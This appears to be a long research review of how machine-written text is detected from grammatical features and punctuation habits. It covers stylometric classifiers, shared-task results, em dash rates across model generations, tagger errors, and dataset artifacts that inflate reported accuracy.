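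Length probably explains most of that large gap, since a longer summary has more chances to contain a template. Per word, GPT-4o produced 0.041 templates and people 0.040. Other differences remain after correcting for length. Llama 3 reached 0.151 per word on the same task, and on news all nine models had at least 0.024, compared with 0.013 for people. On medical reviews, which are formulaic even when people write them, only two of the nine models exceeded the human rate. Shaib and colleagues do not propose templates as a detector.

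### Ten sentences about one subject

Counting features separately works very well when all the texts are of one kind. *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples* (Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues, 2025) compared the openings of 2,424 Wikipedia articles with ten-sentence descriptions of the same subjects by six models, including GPT-4 and LLaMa 3. The detector used 3,000 frequencies of word classes, dictionary forms of words, grammatical relations and markers such as tense. On subjects that were not in its training data, it distinguished GPT-4 from Wikipedia with 98% accuracy and did at least as well on the other five models. A detector using a ready-made list of 196 stylistic features reached 94% on GPT-4.

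This result is impressive because a typical sample had only 150 to 250 words. However, the detector could partly rely on vocabulary and on how many facts a text contained, as well as on grammar, because GPT-4 overused words like "significant", "notable" and "despite", and Wikipedia had more dates and proper names.

GPT-4's part-of-speech frequencies stayed close to their average across texts, while Wikipedia's varied widely. Przystalski and colleagues point out that this difference may be unsurprising, since many different people wrote the Wikipedia samples.

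The narrower range of values in machine text affects the choice of classifier. Suppose GPT-4's share of noun–noun bigrams is nearly always between 4% and 6%, while human shares range from 1% to 12%. A share of 5% then suggests machine text, while 2% or 10% suggests human text. Logistic regression on that share alone cannot represent this, because its score can only rise or only fall as the share increases. A decision tree can, by splitting at 4% and 6%.

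When Przystalski and colleagues left one model's texts out of training at a time and tested the detector on them, it still detected 88.2% of the texts by GPT-4, 94.1% of those by LLaMa 3 and over 99% of those by each other model. Changing the genre reduced performance much more. On a benchmark that trains detectors on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents and tests them on news and reviews, the same method had a macro-F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.66 for the benchmark's own logistic regression.

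### The stylometric entry to PAN 2025

PAN is a long-running series of contests in authorship analysis. For its 2025 contest, entrants had to rate how likely each text was to be machine-written. The texts included essays, news and 19th-century fiction, and many of the machine texts came from models told to copy a particular author's style. Ochab, who also worked on the Wikipedia study, and a new group of colleagues concluded from the poor cross-genre result that they needed much more varied training data. Ochab and colleagues built their entry as follows:

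1. They collected 563,571 texts from seven public datasets. (Their abstract calls these machine-generated, but the total includes the human texts in the datasets.)
2. They ran spaCy on every text to find each word's dictionary form, part of speech, morphology (such as tense and number) and grammatical relation to another word.
3. They computed the frequencies of four groups of features: runs of one to three dictionary forms, runs of one to four parts of speech including punctuation, pairs of grammatical relations, and single morphological labels. A cap of 1,500 per group left 4,594 features.
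4. They trained gradient-boosted trees with a program called LightGBM. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions about feature values that ends in a score. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that remain, and sums their scores. The largest version had 1,500 trees.
5. They trained ten such classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and averaged the probabilities.

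The organisers ranked entrants by the average of five measures, including AUROC and F1, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives final figures from Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*:

| Place | Method | Mean score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuned language model | 0.989 | 0.6% |
| 2 | Neural network on graphs of grammatical relations | 0.929 | 2.0% |
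| Baseline | Frequencies of 1,000 words and short phrases | 0.922 | 10.6% |
| 13 | Shares of word classes, plus word frequencies | 0.901 | 2.9% |
| 14 | Neural network on phrase-structure patterns | 0.899 | 8.4% |
| 15 | Ochab and colleagues' entry | 0.897 | 12.4% |
| Baseline | Binoculars | 0.863 | 26.3% |

(Ochab and colleagues' own paper gives 0.844, because the organisers later corrected an error in the scoring.)

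The entry trained on half a million texts and used a full grammatical analysis. It beat Binoculars but lost to a simple baseline that used no grammatical labels and far less training data. Grammatical features can still produce better results. The runner-up also used grammatical relations, but it passed them to a neural network and added disguised texts to its training data. Scores from second to fifteenth place span only 0.032, while the winner leads the runner-up by 0.060.

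### Detection from grammatical relations alone

Most of these entries mix grammar with vocabulary, so their scores don't measure how well grammar alone can identify machine text. Ahmed and Hammond (2026) removed the words altogether in *Dependency AI*. Their detector, DependencyAI, uses a parser, a program that links each word in a sentence to another and labels the link. For "The tired nurse closed the heavy door", the labels are determiner, modifier, subject, root (the main verb), determiner, modifier, object. These labels are more informative than parts of speech, which would mark both "nurse" and "door" as nouns.

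DependencyAI discards the links as well as the words and keeps only the sequence of labels. It counts single labels and adjacent pairs, gives less weight to those that occur in nearly every text, and passes the result to LightGBM. Ahmed and Hammond tested it on a seven-way task, in which the detector has to say whether a text came from a person or from one of six models. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Apart from the first row, each row below shows a kind of text that was absent from training:

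| Test texts | DependencyAI accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy | A frequent wrong label (share of DependencyAI's errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, all in training | 88.9% | 97.0% | – |
| Peer reviews | 61.2% | 69.5% | Cohere (46.1%) |
| Reddit posts | 60.9% | 74.5% | human (35.8%) |
| Student essays | 59.1% | 78.3% | davinci-003 (37.1%) |
| WikiHow articles | 44.3% | 68.4% | human (66.2%) |
| Wikipedia articles | 34.3% | 51.9% | Dolly-v2 (69.7%) |
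| Research abstracts | 28.5% | 36.6% | Dolly-v2 (86.7%) |

The detector scored 88.9% on familiar kinds of text, which is high given that it has no access to vocabulary. The best older feature-based detector in the comparison scored 50.4%. On unfamiliar kinds, it tends to misattribute formal, informative prose to Dolly-v2 and instructions to people. Apparently it learned what kind of prose each source tended to produce in the training data, and it still relies on that when the genre changes.

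Some of these errors would be harmless in practice, because mistaking a ChatGPT abstract for one by Dolly-v2 still identifies it as machine-written. The WikiHow errors are more serious. The detector mislabelled 55.7% of those texts, and 66.2% of the errors were machine texts labelled human, so it missed machine texts amounting to about 37% of the WikiHow test set. It would also be useful to know how many human-written abstracts and Wikipedia texts the detector attributed to Dolly-v2, but Ahmed and Hammond group the errors by the label given, not by the true source.

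In a simpler human-or-machine test, with training and testing within each language, DependencyAI was 99.5% accurate in Russian, 98.0% in English, 97.9% in German, 96.9% in Italian and 92.7% in Chinese. It beat XLM-R, a fine-tuned multilingual network, in Russian, English and German. Using pairs of labels helped most in Chinese, where it raised accuracy by about five percentage points over single labels. A survey, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), describes similar success in Japanese, where part-of-speech bigrams, phrase patterns and function words perfectly separated human texts from those of seven models in some settings.

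### Which constructions differ

The simplest comparison counts each part of speech separately. In *Team SINAI-INTA at PAN 2025*, Jimeno-Gonzalez, Martínez-Cámara and colleagues (2025) compared the human and machine texts in the PAN contest's training data. The machine texts had more nouns, adjectives, determiners and prepositions, while the human texts had more pronouns, adverbs, conjunctions and punctuation. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports the same tendency in essays, where those written by LLMs had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than people's own.

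These shifts tend to occur together because they depend on the style of writing. People need pronouns and past-tense verbs to tell a story about what happened to them, and nouns to explain a policy. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) interprets low counts of past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns as signs that the writing has moved away from narrative. A detector that treats these two signs as independent therefore counts some of the same evidence twice.

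A fair comparison has to hold the subject and genre constant. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, did this by cutting each human text into two pieces of about 500 words. They gave the first piece to a model, asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second piece. The texts ranged from podcasts to academic articles. The features were 66 linguistic categories devised by Douglas Biber, a linguist who studies how language varies between situations. GPT-4o differed from people most clearly in these:

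| Construction | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "She crossed the yard, *humming to herself*" | 5.3 times |
| *That*-clause as subject | "*That he left* surprised us" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "salt *and* pepper" | 1.9 times |
| Passive without an agent | "The window was broken" | about half |

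A random forest trained on all 66 features classified each text as written by a human or by one of six models. It was right 66% of the time, and when it was wrong, it had usually mistaken one size of a model for another size of the same model. It labelled 4.2% of the machine texts as human and 9.8% of the human texts as machine-written.

Such differences may be smaller in scientific prose, since it is already dense with nouns. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a regression on linguistic features separated human from LLM text with an AUROC of only 0.65. The LLM texts had more adverbial clauses and negations, and fewer conjunctions, than the human texts.

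A study of news writing seems to contradict the table above. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) analysed opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* and imitations by six models, which were given the headline and the first three words. They used the English Resource Grammar, a hand-built computer grammar that distinguishes nearly 300 syntactic constructions. In samples of 25,000 sentences, the journalists used 1,736 participial clauses and the models 1,116 on average. The models used more relative clauses (6,721 against 4,929) and more questions (428 against 268).

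The reversal is most likely due to the choice of models. Four of the six were versions of the original LLaMA, which Meta released without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Reinhart and colleagues found that Llama 3 models without this training used Biber's features at close to human rates. Differences in genre and in what counts as a participial clause probably contribute too. The claim that machines overuse participial clauses is therefore reasonable for recent chat models, but not for language models in general.

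Zamaraeva and colleagues also measured diversity, using an entropy score that rises as a writer uses the available categories more evenly. For syntactic constructions, the journalists scored 3.34 and the models between 3.22 and 3.28. For finer grammatical classes of words, however, five of the six models scored higher than the journalists, so whether machine text is less diverse depends on which categories one counts. With only nine datasets to compare, none of the differences in individual common constructions remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

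Zamaraeva and colleagues also compared the models with 12 journalists who had more than 100 sentences each. The journalists tended to differ more from each other than from the models, while the models were all very similar. The result held when they reduced the model samples to the size of the human ones. They conclude that an LLM resembles an "average" human author, which fits the narrow spread of GPT-4's frequencies in the Wikipedia study. *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (Zanotto and Aroyehun, 2025), which surveyed 11 models and eight kinds of text, also found more variation among human texts.

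This makes detection harder than the high accuracies suggest. If model text falls near the middle of the human range, it is also close to the writing of people with an ordinary style. A detector can recognise a writer with unusual grammar as human, but it has less evidence to distinguish other people from models.

### Where the differences come from

Llama 3 offers the best evidence because Meta published it both as a base model, which only continues text, and as an instruction-tuned version. The tuned versions used present participial clauses, nominalisations and the other marked constructions far more than people did, while the base versions used them at close to human rates. The 70-billion-parameter models used these constructions about as often as the 8-billion ones, so scaling up a model does not by itself make its grammar more human.

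Logistic regression distinguished human text from each tuned model's text with at least 90% accuracy, but reached only about 75% for the base models. The base models may have been harder to detect partly because Reinhart and colleagues asked the models to continue a text, which is exactly what a base model does.

It is less clear why instruction tuning has this effect. The tuned models also differ from one another. GPT-4o, for example, avoids joining clauses with "and", while Llama 3 does it more than people do. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that the people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences at each company, or that the companies used different practice tasks, such as summarising. Companies publish too little about the training process for researchers to confirm either explanation.

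Shaib and colleagues traced templates to pre-training, the earlier and much larger stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They used OLMo, a model whose training data are public. About 75% of OLMo's templates of six part-of-speech labels were among the 50,000 most common such sequences in a 10-billion-token sample of that data, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences from its output. The model also learned templates early. At the first saved checkpoint, it already predicted text that matched them much better than other text.

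The comparison with random sequences is weak because templates are common sequences by definition, and a sequence that is common in one large body of English is likely to be common in another. Templates from human summaries would have made a better control. Still, the two accounts are compatible, since pre-training can supply the patterns and instruction tuning can then change how often the model uses each one. This would also explain why random sampling doesn't remove templates. When Shaib and colleagues varied the settings that make OLMo's word choices more random, the share of its film summaries containing a template stayed between 95.8% and 97.8%.

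If tuning sets the rates, each company's models should have their own grammatical profile, and that profile should change when the company changes its training. Science in Poland reports that Rudnicka and Juzek found differences in sentence structure between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and between generations of the same model.

### When the tagger is wrong

Every feature in this section depends on a program that labels words, and that program makes mistakes. A single wrong label spoils every n-gram that contains it. Suppose a tagger gets 97% of words right in edited prose and 90% in chat messages, and that its errors are independent. These are the shares of n-grams with every label correct:

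| | Edited prose | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|
| Bigrams | 94% | 81% |
| Runs of four | 89% | 66% |

Tagging errors are probably more common in human texts, because people make typing mistakes, use slang and leave sentences unfinished more than chat models do. For example, a tagger trained on newspapers might label the "u" in "call u later" as a proper noun. The tagged text then has one fewer pronoun, and pronouns are one of the main signs of a human writer. The errors would only add noise if they were the same in human and machine texts. Shaib and colleagues rely on something similar when they assume that frequent templates outweigh tagging errors.

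Parser errors can also serve as a signal. In DependencyAI's English tests, the most useful feature was a label meaning "unspecified relation", which the parser assigns when it cannot determine how a word fits into the sentence. Ahmed and Hammond suggest that this happens because of unusual grammar or the parser's limits. The detector may therefore partly measure how often the parser fails, and stray symbols or broken formatting could cause failures as easily as a person's style could. A new version of the parser could also change the feature's values even if the texts stayed the same. The same label was the strongest feature in Russian, the language with the highest accuracy.

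Restricting the analysis to sentences that the English Resource Grammar accepts as well-formed is likely to exclude some of the most irregular human sentences. The grammar can analyse about 94% of well-edited English sentences and gives no structure for the rest.

Outside a few well-studied languages, the tools for this analysis may not exist. According to Przystalski and colleagues, spaCy has models for about 24 languages, some much more complete than others, and the ready-made feature list they tried covers five languages. If a language has only a weak tagger, a developer would need to check its labels by hand on both human and machine texts before trusting any difference in the n-grams.

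## Why do language models have punctuation habits, and how long do the habits last?

A program can count punctuation without a tagger, which avoids the labelling errors that distort grammatical features. Many people treat the em dash (—) as a sign of machine writing. This belief had some basis, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 used about three times as many em dashes as human essayists. By September 2026, however, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic used far fewer than people do.

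A detector trained on text from the older models now counts the em dash as evidence in the wrong direction. Companies can evidently change a punctuation habit from one version to the next, and their models then develop other habits.

### Turning punctuation into numbers

The usual tool is a regular expression, a short pattern that a program searches for in a text. One pattern might match a space followed by a full stop. Another might match a word between double asterisks, which mark bold type in Markdown, a plain-text formatting convention. The program counts the matches, divides by the length of the text and multiplies by 1,000.

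A text of 2,400 characters with three em dashes has 1.25 em dashes per 1,000 characters. Some researchers divide by words instead. An English word takes up about six characters, including the space after it, so the same text has about 400 words and about 7.5 em dashes per 1,000 words.

The program also has to distinguish marks that look alike:

| Feature | Variants |
|---|---|
| Dashes | em dash (—), en dash (–), hyphen (-), double hyphen (--) |
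| Quotation marks | curly (“ ”) or straight (" ") |
| Ellipsis | one character (…) or three full stops (...) |
| Full stops | with or without a space before them |
| Formatting | Markdown's marks for bold, italics, headings and code |

Software often determines these choices more than the writer does. Most keyboards have no em dash key, so people rely on a shortcut or automatic correction, and many word processors turn straight quotation marks into curly ones. Databases also change characters. *em—ergence of the em—dash* (Czuma, 2026) reports that an initial search of PubMed, a large index of medical papers, found no em dashes. PubMed standardises punctuation and keeps the original typographic marks in only about 0.6% of abstracts. A detector that relies on em dashes would therefore be useless on PubMed abstracts.

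Templates can also distort dash counts. Press releases from members of the US Congress often open with a city, a state and a dash, so *the em—dash em—beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026) deleted these openings before counting. It also excluded dashes in number ranges and between names, as in "Biden—Harris", and counted dashes with and without spaces separately, because Associated Press style puts spaces around a dash and Chicago style does not.

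### How far surface features go

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026), in *SV-Detect*, measured how well a detector can do with features of this kind. Their main detector, also called SV-Detect, runs a text through a language model and measures how closely the model's internal activations align with directions that separate machine text from human text. To find out how much of its success came from visible style, they trained a logistic regression on regular-expression counts alone. The table gives AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100, on two benchmarks:

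| Test texts | Regular expressions | Full SV-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE, generated | 76–77 | 99 |
| MIRAGE, polished by a model | 81–82 | 95 |
| MIRAGE, rewritten by a model | 76 | 94–95 |
| DetectRL, direct output | 91 | 100 |
| DetectRL, output from altered prompts | 90 | 100 |
| DetectRL, paraphrased | 89 | 100 |
| DetectRL, deliberately corrupted | 88 | 100 |

The simple counts reached 76–82 on MIRAGE and 88–91 on DetectRL, well above guessing but clearly below the full detector. Besides punctuation, they cover connectives such as "moreover", stock words such as "showcase", the length of the text, and refusals and labels left over from a chatbot's reply. They also cover capital letters in the middle of words, which are a by-product of the deliberate corruption in DetectRL. Em dashes were among the features with the largest weights, but Vishnyakov and Gaintseva don't report a score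 for punctuation alone.

They also chose the list after examining which words and marks the full detector relied on in the same benchmarks, and they tested it only on the kinds of text used in training. DetectRL's machine texts come from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and an early Claude. The scores are therefore a fair estimate of how well surface features work when the detector was trained on text from the same models, but they are probably too high for newer models.

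### Where the em dash habit came from

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, compared the em dash rates of twelve models. Each wrote essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, usually ten of them, first with no restriction and then with an instruction to write plain paragraphs without Markdown. A selection of the results, in em dashes per 1,000 words:

| Writer | No restriction | Told to avoid Markdown |
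|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.23 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The human average covers a wide range, from 0.33 in one essay to 17.12 in another. The model figures are also rough. In a second run of the unrestricted test, GPT-5.4's rate was 0.75, about half its rate in the first run.

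Models may pick up the habit from the text they learn from. In an interview with Drucker (2026), *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*, the computer scientist Mustafa Ocal argues that companies give extra weight to admired prose, and that celebrated authors and journalists use em dashes constantly. Freeburg cites Sean Goedecke's alternative suggestion that the habit comes from digitised books from the 19th century, when em dash use peaked. Both ideas are plausible, but Ocal gives no measurements. Training text alone can't easily explain why Llama used no em dashes in about 40,000 words while GPT-4.1 used ten per thousand words, unless the companies' training texts differ far more than people assume.

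Freeburg's own explanation is that the habit comes from formatting. Much of the text on programming sites is in Markdown, which uses hyphens to start list items and draw dividing lines. A model trained on this text might learn to mark every boundary with some kind of dash. In ordinary prose, the em dash is the only kind still acceptable for this purpose.

The experiment gives this theory mixed support. When told to avoid Markdown, nearly every model stopped using headings, bullet points and bold type, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 kept most of their em dashes, as the theory predicts. But Claude Opus 4.6 used 98% fewer em dashes. Freeburg attributes the difference to how each company tuned its models, and concedes that the theory is hard to test because it can explain both results. Nobody has yet tested it by counting how often dashes mark a boundary in the training text.

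Freeburg also compared the base version of a small Llama 3.1 model with its instruction-tuned version, and takes the result as evidence that the tendency to use em dashes exists before tuning. The base model produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the tuned model produced none. Four dashes are very little evidence, and the rate is well below the human average, so the result does not show that the base model overuses em dashes. Comparing the base and tuned versions of a model that does overuse them would be a much better test.

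Instruction tuning and the other training that follows the first stage are the best-supported explanation, though the evidence is indirect. Rates differ enormously between companies and can change quickly within one. At OpenAI, they fell from 10.62 for GPT-4.1 to 1.43 for GPT-5.4. This agrees with the earlier finding that tuned Llama models depart from human grammar much more than base versions do. But a new version may also have new training text, so the fall at OpenAI doesn't prove that the later training was the cause. Freeburg cites more direct evidence, a 2024 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted the frequency of em dashes in response to users' preferences.

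Explanations for why tuning might favour em dashes are mostly guesswork. The people who rate a model's answers may like prose that looks polished. According to McGill University, the journalist Alex Hern has suggested that work on chatbot content in Africa shaped the models' style. His example is the word "delve", which is more common in African English, but an argument about vocabulary may not apply to dashes.

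### The em dash across model versions

Freeburg's measurements stop in March 2026. The best source for later models is Graphite, a digital marketing agency, which counted em dashes in web articles by people and by nine models on the same topics. Graphite sells advice on online content and benefits from the attention such a study attracts, but it has put the articles and the counts online, so anyone can repeat the count.

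Druck (2026) found in Graphite's report *AI Tells* that GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than human articles from before ChatGPT, while Claude Opus 5 used them at close to the human rate. Two weeks later, Graphite's update to *AI Tells* (2026) added Claude Opus 5.5, which used em dashes 99% less often than Claude Opus 5.

The 99% figure compares Opus 5.5 with its predecessor, Opus 5, which already used em dashes about as often as people do. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that the rate fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words in Opus 5 to 0.015 in Opus 5.5, or one em dash in about 67,000 words.

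The update also reports that Astra's rate is 95% lower than GPT-5's. If the human rate in Graphite's articles is near Opus 5's 2.9, the percentages together imply a rate of about 0.35 for Astra and about 7 for GPT-5. OpenAI's models would then have gone from more than twice the human rate to about an eighth of it.

The change in Claude before Opus 5 is harder to estimate. Freeburg measured 9.09 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Graphite measured 2.92 for Opus 5, but one used essays and the other web articles, so part of the difference may come from the task.

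Em dashes have recently become rarer in chat replies, as they have in articles. 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味* (2026) reports a test in which the firm Artificial Analysis put 900 English questions to several models without further instructions. Claude's previous version averaged 6.4 em dashes per reply, while Claude Fable 5.2 uses about one in every 20 replies. The new replies are also 43% shorter, but the rate per word still fell by almost 99%. Removing the dashes didn't make the writing seem more natural. In a comparison of the two versions, Fable 5.2 had an estimated 25% chance of being the more natural one.

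Developers have explained little about these habits. Brewster (2026) reports that Altman announced in November 2025 that OpenAI had tuned GPT-5.1 to suppress em dashes when users ask it to. Ocal told Drucker in June 2026 that such instructions now worked better but that the models' default behaviour had hardly changed. Freeburg's figures contradict the claim about default behaviour for OpenAI, since GPT-5.4 already had a low rate without any instruction. 爱范儿 notes that Anthropic has not said what caused the fall in Fable 5.2. Druck, Graphite's chief AI officer, told Franzen that developers probably test for well-known habits and try to remove them, but called this a guess.

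### New habits for old

Em dashes are only one of the patterns Graphite tracked. It calls a word, a phrase or a phrase with gaps a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers and it is common enough to measure reliably. Across the nine models, Druck reports nearly 13,000 tells, and 65% of them belong to a single model family. Claude Opus 5, for example, used the phrase "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people did.

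The patterns also change between models in the same family. Of the tells found in GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, two successive OpenAI models, only 45% appear in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. The number of tells changes little, however. Astra has about 3,700, slightly more than Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 has 2,548, compared with 2,666 for Opus 5.

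The fixed cut-off makes the turnover look faster than it is. If Sol uses a phrase at 2.1 times the human rate and Astra uses it at 1.9 times, the phrase drops off the list although almost nothing has changed. All the models also wrote from the same prompt, and a different prompt would probably produce a somewhat different list. Neither problem can explain differences as large as 14 or 17 times.

Word use doesn't steadily become more human with each new version either. Graphite compared how often models and people use each word and summarized the differences as one number, where 0 would mean identical usage. Franzen reports that the number fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, but rose from 0.101 for Sol to 0.109 for Astra, OpenAI's newest model. Astra also used far fewer em dashes than people did.

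Most of Graphite's patterns are words, so they are only indirect evidence about punctuation. Gruber (2026) quotes a comparison by *The Economist* that measured punctuation directly. Only Claude still used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer than any other writer in the study. The models also used fewer commas and semicolons than people, and hardly any parentheses. Graphite found that Claude Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as people, perhaps because Graphite used different human texts. Opus 5.5 came out after the *Economist* comparison.

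*The Economist* gives two reasons for the sparse punctuation. The models write longer sentences, with "and" as their most overused word, and they don't quote experts. The second reason has more to do with the task than with style, because a model with no interviews has nobody to quote. Sparse punctuation may still be an older and more durable trait than the em dash habit, since the machine texts in the 2025 PAN contest also had less punctuation than the human ones. But KatFishNet found the reverse for commas in Korean, so a rule about commas in one language can't simply be applied to another.

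### People change their punctuation too

A detector also needs a stable human rate to compare against, and published writing has changed. Czuma counted em dashes in the Discussion sections of 69,632 papers on medRxiv, a server for medical papers not yet published in a journal, and in 146,239 congressional press releases. The press-release figures below cover only unspaced dashes in prose.

| Year | medRxiv Discussions with an em dash | Em dashes per 1,000 characters in press releases |
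|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.6% | 0.100 |
| 2022 | 4.0% | 0.104 |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 0.105 |
| 2024 | 8.0% | 0.116 |
| 2025 | 20.3% | 0.217 |

In the first four months of 2026 the medRxiv share was 20.9%, so the rise may have levelled off. Brewster studied 1,276 essays from 143 publications on the newsletter platform Substack and found a similar increase. Top essays went from about one em dash per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to nearly five in early 2026.

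The most likely cause is that more people write or edit with language models. On medRxiv the share barely moved in the Acknowledgments, which few authors would ask a model to polish, so a change in the server's software probably isn't the explanation. In Congress the number of hyphens stayed steady, which suggests that the new dashes aren't converted hyphens. The 224 offices present in every year also nearly doubled their own rate of dashes in 2025. The congressional result is less secure. Template dashes remained near the start of about 5% of the cleaned releases. Czuma had set a limit of 2% in advance, and so calls the result exploratory. A new Congress also took office in January 2025 and brought new staff.

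If models caused the rise in em dashes, the rate should fall again as writers move to models like GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. If it stays high, people have probably adopted the habit themselves.

Even at its peak, the em dash was weak evidence that any one paper had been written with a model's help. In 2025, 32.1% of medRxiv papers that declared the use of a generative model had an em dash in the Discussion, against 19.9% of the rest. Finding one therefore raises the odds that a paper declared such use by a factor of only about 1.6. The true difference between users and non-users may be larger, because many authors don't declare their use and the program that found the declarations made mistakes. Still, about two-thirds of the declaring papers had no em dash there.

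Some people are also trying to avoid the known signs, though the evidence is anecdotal. TBPN Digest's *Has AI ruined the em dash* (2025) mentions an influencer who warned followers to remove em dashes to avoid being accused of using AI. Miranda (2026), in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already*, describes advice to "dial back the em dashes" from readers who thought the posts sounded machine-made, although Miranda had picked up the habit from a writing manual. Druck told Franzen about a colleague who joked about adding mistakes on purpose, and about a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had typed the em dash on a slide. Graphite has not studied this behaviour systematically.

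Avoidance may be common, but it had not lowered the totals on medRxiv or Substack by early 2026. Those totals combine people's own punctuation with their models', so many individual writers could have dropped the mark without the totals falling.

### What happens to a detector with fixed weights

Suppose a developer trained a logistic regression on human essays and output from GPT-4.1. The em dash would get a positive weight. With an invented weight of 0.3 for each em dash per 1,000 words, it would add these amounts to a text's score:

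| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Most dash-heavy human essay | 17.12 | 5.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 3.19 |
| Average of the human essays | 3.23 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

(The last rate comes from Graphite's articles and the others from Freeburg's essays, so the comparison is approximate.)

With everything else equal, the detector would now rate the average human essay as more machine-like than text by Claude Opus 5.5, and it would give the highest score to the person who uses the most em dashes. The gap between the average human essay and Claude's text is about 0.96, which multiplies the estimated odds of machine authorship by 2.6.

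Training the detector on text from newer models would correct the sign of the weight for a while. But people still use older models, so a realistic training set would contain text from several generations. Machine texts would then lie on both sides of the human average, and a single weight would shrink towards zero. A decision tree could flag both very high and very low rates, but some human essays have such rates too.

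A low rate of em dashes is also weak evidence that a model wrote a text, because many people use none. Before ChatGPT, about 96% of medRxiv Discussions had no em dashes. If a new model never uses them, their absence from a Discussion raises the odds that the model wrote it by a factor of 1/0.96, or about 4%.

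## How much of the reported accuracy comes from the way the test data were built?

On three collections of English research abstracts, line breaks and double spaces separate human from machine texts almost perfectly, because the human abstracts came from files with short, fixed line lengths. A detector trained on such data can score very well without learning anything about how people or models write. On Korean text, KatFishNet's average AUROC falls from 80.6 to 67.7 when the human and machine texts have similar lengths and comma counts.

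The Korean drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. Line breaks every 76 characters are an artifact of how the data were collected, but language models do use more commas in Korean than people do. A benchmark that evens out the commas therefore removes some real evidence along with the artifacts.

### A length counter that looks like a detector

Suppose a researcher collects 100 student essays of 150 to 250 words and asks a model to answer the same questions, and it produces 100 essays of 300 to 500 words. A rule that labels every essay over 275 words as machine-written would classify all 200 correctly. But it would misclassify a 400-word student essay, or a 200-word essay that someone requested from the model.

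Length is a shortcut here, meaning a difference between the human and machine texts that comes from how the dataset was built. Testing on a held-out fifth of the essays doesn't expose the problem, because the model's essays are longer there too. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm detection, makes this point about the usual 80/20 split. It recommends testing on at least one other dataset and repeating the test with length controlled.

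The usual remedy is to match the human and machine texts. *Detecting the Machine* paired each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count. Not all benchmarks do this. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, checked ten collections of human and machine scientific writing. Length alone gave an AUROC of about 0.78 on two of them and 0.67 or less on the other eight.

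### Line breaks, double spaces and stray commas

Formatting mattered far more than length. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features that don't depend on which words a text contains, such as sentence length and the rates of punctuation, digits and capital letters. Its macro-F1 ranged from 0.83 to 0.997 across the ten collections.

The highest scores were on abstracts from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. On these, four formatting features (line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and em dashes) had an AUROC of at least 0.94 on their own. The human abstracts kept the line wrapping of their source files, with a median line of 76 characters, while the models returned each abstract as a continuous block. In one collection, every human abstract contained a double space but only 2% of the machine abstracts did, so checking for a double space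 was enough to tell them apart with 99% accuracy.

Neural detectors can exploit the same accident, provided they can see it. Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned two networks on the arXiv abstracts. RoBERTa's input keeps line breaks and repeated spaces, while DeBERTa's discards them before the network sees the text. The table gives macro-F1:

| Collection of abstracts | 27 surface features | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
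|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval-2024 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING-2025 | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

When Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested the RoBERTa detectors on four collections without the formatting difference, macro-F1 was 0.333, the score a detector gets by giving every text the same label. The last two columns alone are therefore not enough to conclude that RoBERTa is a much better detector. When they standardised the spaces, line breaks, quotation marks and dashes before training, the average on the four collections rose to 0.652.

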